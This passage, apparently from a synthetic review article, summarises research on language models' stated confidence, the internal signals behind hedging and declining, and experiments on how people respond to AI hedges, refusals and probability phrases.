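Steering ten of the components cut Qwen's calibration error on questions about obscure facts from 0.49 to 0.11. Overwriting them cut Llama's from 0.57 to 0.018, but a model can get an error that low by stating the same low number every time. If a model is right on 20% of questions and always states 20%, its calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.160. Llama's Brier score after overwriting was almost the same, at 0.161. Gentler steering gave a lower score of 0.146, which suggests that some useful variation in its stated confidence survived. On MMLU, where Llama is presumably right far more often, overwriting the components reduced its calibration error by only 3%.

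### Words, refusals and numbers

These experiments on stated confidence all asked for numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared numbers with hedging and declining, using short logic stories and Qwen3-4B. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model should say the pencil *might* be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say the pencil *is* in the blue one.

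The model was almost always certain when it should have been. The table shows how often it was certain when it should have been in doubt, and how many of those errors the researchers corrected by tripling the activity of 20 features.

| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
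| A score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The researchers chose the 20 features for their effect on words like "might", but the same features also produced some refusals. Hedging and declining therefore seem to share part of a mechanism in this model. The model's scores hardly changed, because it already gave the score of 5 a probability of about 95%.

The 80% figure may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to the yes/no question. A model that had worked out that the pencil might be in either box could reasonably be certain of that conclusion and rate its confidence 5. Even so, the result is a reason not to measure a model's doubt by a number from one prompt.

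Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model expresses certainty by default, through a broad set of features, and expresses doubt only when a small dedicated group of features overrides that default. Suppressing the 20 uncertainty features cut correct expressions of doubt from 99% to 0%, but the model kept making definite statements when the 20 leading certainty features were suppressed.

This may not contradict the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, because the two studies tested different things. Claude had to recognise a name, while Qwen had to detect that a story left two possibilities open. A model could default to declining when a name is unfamiliar and to certainty in all other cases. It would then decline to answer about Michael Batkin but be overconfident about the pencil. The difference could also come from how the two companies trained their models.

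### A model that never learned to admit ignorance

The studies so far mostly examine models after post-training, which may have created or distorted the link between internal signals and expressed doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese, with no post-training. They tested it on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 real events with an invented act added. One of these mixed items combines the poet Su Shi's real success in the imperial examination of 1057 with an invented claim that he presented the art of flying.

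Average perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is to a model, was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. The model's predictions therefore reflected something about which events happened. But when it continued such texts, it didn't express more doubt about unfamiliar subjects. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of those to familiar ones.

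The researchers trace this to a habit of classical writers. An official would tell the emperor "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model learned the phrase as etiquette that goes with familiar kinds of question. This fits Kalai and colleagues' point that base models learn in which situations writers admit ignorance.

Chen and colleagues also report that the internal signal grew during training while expressions of doubt stayed flat. The ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, but they tracked it with only three prompts of each kind. The full comparison is more convincing. In it, six of the eight models, including English and Japanese ones, had higher perplexity on invented events than on real ones.

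Perplexity is still an imperfect sign of doubt. A sentence about a poet who presents the art of flying is surprising whether or not a model knows anything about Su Shi. Perplexity also measures how well the model predicts text that the researchers supplied, not how confident it is in its own answer. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that predicting text didn't by itself teach these models to express doubt about what they didn't know.

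### Does the model know more than it reports?

Miao and Ungar call poor stated confidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". In their view, the model already holds a good estimate of whether it is right, but the process that writes the reply doesn't use it. Cacioli takes a similar view.

Training results give some support to the idea that models already have an internal signal of confidence that they don't report accurately. Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions was enough to make Gemma's stated confidence informative. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports training that cut calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05 while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. It concludes that the training mainly changed a late step that turns an existing signal into a stated number. But as with GPT-3's arithmetic, the model may instead have learned which kinds of question it tends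 to get wrong.

The main objection is that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A probe learns from many labelled answers and can use anything in the activations that correlates with being right, such as the topic or an unusual word. Wagner's word classifier did well on SelfAware without a language model, so a probe could succeed there by detecting the same words. Mazzaccara and colleagues found some features that were reliably more active when the model was rightly certain. A probe could have used these features to detect certainty, even though they contributed almost nothing to the model's choice of words.

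Interventions can answer this objection, but only for the signal that the researchers change. Interventions on familiar names, on the three directions for declining and on the 20 uncertainty features changed whether models declined or hedged, so those signals can affect behaviour. The evidence is weaker for the accuracy signal, because Miao and Ungar steered the direction for stated confidence instead, and Wagner didn't intervene on activations. A more direct test would change only the accuracy signal and see whether the model states a different confidence, declines more often or changes its answer. Without such a test, we can say that the activations contain information about accuracy, but not that the model knows it is wrong and says otherwise.

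In some cases, a model's stated probability leaves out little of the information inside the model. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model trained to predict events. On the main test, a probe and the model's stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe had a lower calibration error, 0.044 against 0.093, because the model overstated its high probabilities. Forecasts to which it gave a 93% probability were right 70% of the time. A developer could largely correct this by rescaling the stated probabilities, without looking inside the model.

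A probe can help a developer catch errors whether or not the model uses the signal the probe detects, but it has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Wagner's probes scored at least 0.97 on SelfAware, but the same probes scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on the questions from Reddit.

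## How do people respond to hedges and refusals?

A hedge helps only if it changes what the reader does, for example by making them check the answer. Researchers therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what someone does with the advice (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). A person can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer.

### A warning before a medical answer

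In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

One group saw the replies without hedges. A second group saw replies half of which opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and a third saw replies half of which opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a reply with a hedge was no more likely to be wrong than one without.

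| Replies shown | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Desire to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges seemed to help too, but chance could explain the difference. People who saw no AI replies were slightly more accurate than any other group, and they took less time than those who saw unhedged replies. They searched the web on 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for the unhedged group. But the AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, and today's leading models would presumably do much better on such questions.

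Because the hedges were random, they can't have helped people by marking which replies were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on plain replies (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests the hedges made them more careful with the system as a whole.

Random placement also makes it possible to estimate when a hedge does more good than harm. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.9% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If a reply has probability *p* of being right, the hedge therefore changes the reader's accuracy by

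8.4(1 − *p*) − 3.7*p*

percentage points, which is positive when *p* is below about 0.69. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 0.57. These thresholds are rough, because the figures behind them come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

Even when they saw a first-person hedge, people ended up with the wrong answer on 48% of the questions that the AI got wrong. This is higher than the 40% assumed for the "hard check" in the earlier payoff example, where hedging was never the best choice. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, although they rated it about as trustworthy as they did without the hedges.

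### What readers infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

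People who read the models' usual explanations mostly overestimated how often the models were right. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task, so the explanations conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were likely to be right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people may overestimate accuracy less in everyday use.

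In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and length. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation of a doubtful answer may therefore undo some of the effect of the model's hedge.

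To estimate the effect of faithful wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

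Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the web, which probably explains why hedges improved their answers. A hedge is of limited use to someone who can't find a better answer, although it may still stop them from acting on a doubtful one.

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports the strongest reactions to hedges. In the study, 25 people saw questions about little-known capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply. After hedged openings, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time after emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's", and just as often after plain ones, so a model that never hedges sounds certain even when it doesn't say it is.

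Hedges had a much smaller effect on Kim and colleagues' participants than on those in the capital-cities task, perhaps because Kim and colleagues' participants had to check the answers themselves. In the capital-cities task, "looking it up" only meant clicking a button.

*Relying on the Unreliable* also had people play 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. These payoffs match the reject rule with a penalty of 1, except that the person decides instead of the model. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

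Other players saw an AI confidently give five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then hedge correctly. They made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds, while players who instead saw the AI needlessly hedge five right answers recovered to 98%. Early false confidence did more lasting damage to players' choices than early caution, at least over 50 rounds. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players, which probably raised all these figures.

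A system can also mark which parts of an answer it is unsure of. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking single tokens, the relations stated in an answer, and the whole answer. Marking tokens led people to agree with the AI more often but did not help them spot its errors. Marking relations led them to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying more on the AI. People may have assumed the markings meant the answer had already been checked.

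### When the chatbot answers, people stop saying "I don't know"

A chatbot's answer can also affect whether people admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and always let people decline to answer. Some participants could ask Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

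In half of the groups in Studies 2 to 4, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The table gives shares of all questions.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
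| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped declining to answer, and they got fewer questions right even though they answered more. Some must have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Only Study 2 measured confidence, and there the average without payment rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

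Payment helped a little. In Study 2, people who stood to lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those who didn't, and they got more right. But paid people still lost more money with AI than without it. In Study 3, the paid group with AI lost an average of about 36 cents each over the six questions, while the paid group without AI lost about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when they had access to AI, but none of the three experiments that tested this supported the prediction.

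The results could reflect sensible delegation. The researchers rule this out because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, someone who believes that chatbots are right 80% of the time should answer. The experiments show that people rely heavily on a chatbot's answer when they have no warning, but not that they would be worse off with a better chatbot. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the questions right, except the hardest one.

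The experiments also didn't vary how sure the AI sounded. Showing one group hedged answers, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's green", would test whether a hedge makes people more willing to decline. Giving another group an AI that sometimes declined would test whether people follow its example.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania ran related experiments with ChatGPT. More than half of their participants chose to consult it, and they tended to accept its answers even when the answers were wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and that neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

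### Would users leave a chatbot that often declines?

Critics of the proposal to penalise guessing argue that people use chatbots to get answers, so if one product keeps declining, its users will switch to another that doesn't. The cautious company would lose money, and people might read as many false answers as before, from a competitor. Yona and colleagues observe that most leading models decline few questions and make more errors as a result. The critics would expect this, but companies could have other reasons for it.

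Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how refusals affect satisfaction. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with replies prepared using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the group, the AI declined none, two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason. Half of the answers it gave were wrong.

People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, right answers scored about 0.75 points higher than wrong ones, and answers overall scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. Participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so they weren't simply fooled. They preferred a doubtful answer to none, which is a problem if a company trains its model on such ratings.

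Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI declined to answer two questions. When it declined to answer four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance.

The overall ratings give less support to the commercial objection. After all 18 questions, participants rated the system on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future. The average rating didn't differ significantly between the groups, even when the AI had declined four questions. With groups of this size, a difference of about 0.2 points could have gone undetected, but the results do rule out a large drop.

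People who strongly dislike uncertainty were an exception, rating the system that never declined 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the users most likely to leave a cautious chatbot may be among those who would benefit most from it.

Nahar and colleagues also found that people didn't consider an AI's answers more accurate when it sometimes declined. They take this as a sign that users don't recognise caution as good judgement. But the AI in their experiment declined at random, and half of its remaining answers were wrong in every group, so participants were correct to see no difference. If a chatbot were trained to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong, its remaining answers would be more accurate, and users might come to value that.

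The test was easy in other respects, because participants didn't need the answers, had no rival chatbot to switch to, and typically finished the session in about 17 minutes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants reported less desire to use a system that hedged in the first person. This is some evidence for the objection, but only a stated intention. Conversation logs can show what users wrote after a refusal, but not what they believed or decided. A better test would randomly assign some users of a real chatbot to a more cautious version and count how many were still using it months later.

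### Customers who pay for fewer errors

The usual reply to the commercial objection is that professionals may pay for a product that makes fewer mistakes. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than the more cautious Gemini 4 Carbon if mistakes carry no penalty, but far lower if the penalty is large. A lawyer who might file an invented citation has good reason to choose Carbon, but the reason is weaker for a lawyer who checks every citation, because a false one wastes only the time it takes to check.

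Some professionals use an assistant that sometimes declines to answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studies AVA, an assistant that answers from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. If the reports don't support an answer, AVA replies "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests how to rephrase the question. Over five months, more than 2,200 people in 116 countries signed up, most of them from outside the World Bank. The study associates sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, and interviews suggested that the refusals helped users understand what the tool covers.

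AVA shows that a tool can decline openly and still be useful to professionals, but not that they would pay more for it. The time savings are based on users' own estimates, and people who found the tool useful were more likely to keep using it. The logs contain 3,797 queries from 2,259 registered users, an average of fewer than two each, which means many of them barely tried it. AVA also cites the exact page for each claim, which may have mattered more to users than its refusals.

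If both kinds of customer exist, a company can vary its level of caution by product, with a stricter threshold in a legal or medical product than in a general chatbot, as Nahar and colleagues recommend. Choosing a level is harder for the general chatbot, because people use it to look up both film titles and drug doses.

### One phrase, many probabilities

Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects the probabilities that people attach to common phrases. On average, they take "very likely" to mean about 85%, "quite likely" 72%, "somewhat likely" 59% and "not likely" 21%.

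People vary widely around these averages. In a 1982 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom, the middle half of the values for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. If one person reads "likely" as 55% and another as 85%, and both act only on answers that are more than 75% likely to be right, only the second would act on "It's likely that the warranty covers this." Even if a model always used "likely" for answers with a 70% chance of being right, both people would misjudge that chance.

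Phrases that express intermediate certainty may work worst. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that people mostly agreed on how to treat clear certainty and clear doubt, but varied greatly in how much they relied on phrases between the two.

A fixed vocabulary can reduce the problem. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree well enough on the meanings of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" for these terms to form the basis of standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. A chatbot could use only those five and state the range each covers. It could also print the number beside the phrase, as in "likely (about 70%)", although Kim and colleagues note that people, even experts, often misread numerical probabilities too.

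### A caveat on every answer

Even when people agree on what a hedge means, hedges don't help them if the model hedges every answer. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and it hedges 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Then 60% of the hedged answers are wrong (12 of 20), compared with 10% of the unhedged ones (8 of 80). If the model hedges all 100, 20% of the hedged answers are wrong, the same as the overall error rate, so readers can't use the hedges to pick out the answers more likely to be wrong.

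The game in *Relying on the Unreliable* shows how much players can gain when hedges distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Half of the AI's answers were wrong when it used hedges correctly, so a player who followed the hedges perfectly would score 25 points over 50 rounds. If every answer had carried the same hedge, a player with no other knowledge could expect to score zero, whether they relied on all the answers or looked them all up.

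Uninformative hedges can still make people more careful, as the random ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. But those people saw only eight questions and an AI that was wrong half the time, so extra care helped. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same rough calculation suggests that a first-person hedge on every answer would lower readers' accuracy by about three points. Regular users might also learn to skip a hedge that appears above every answer, and then miss it when they needed it.
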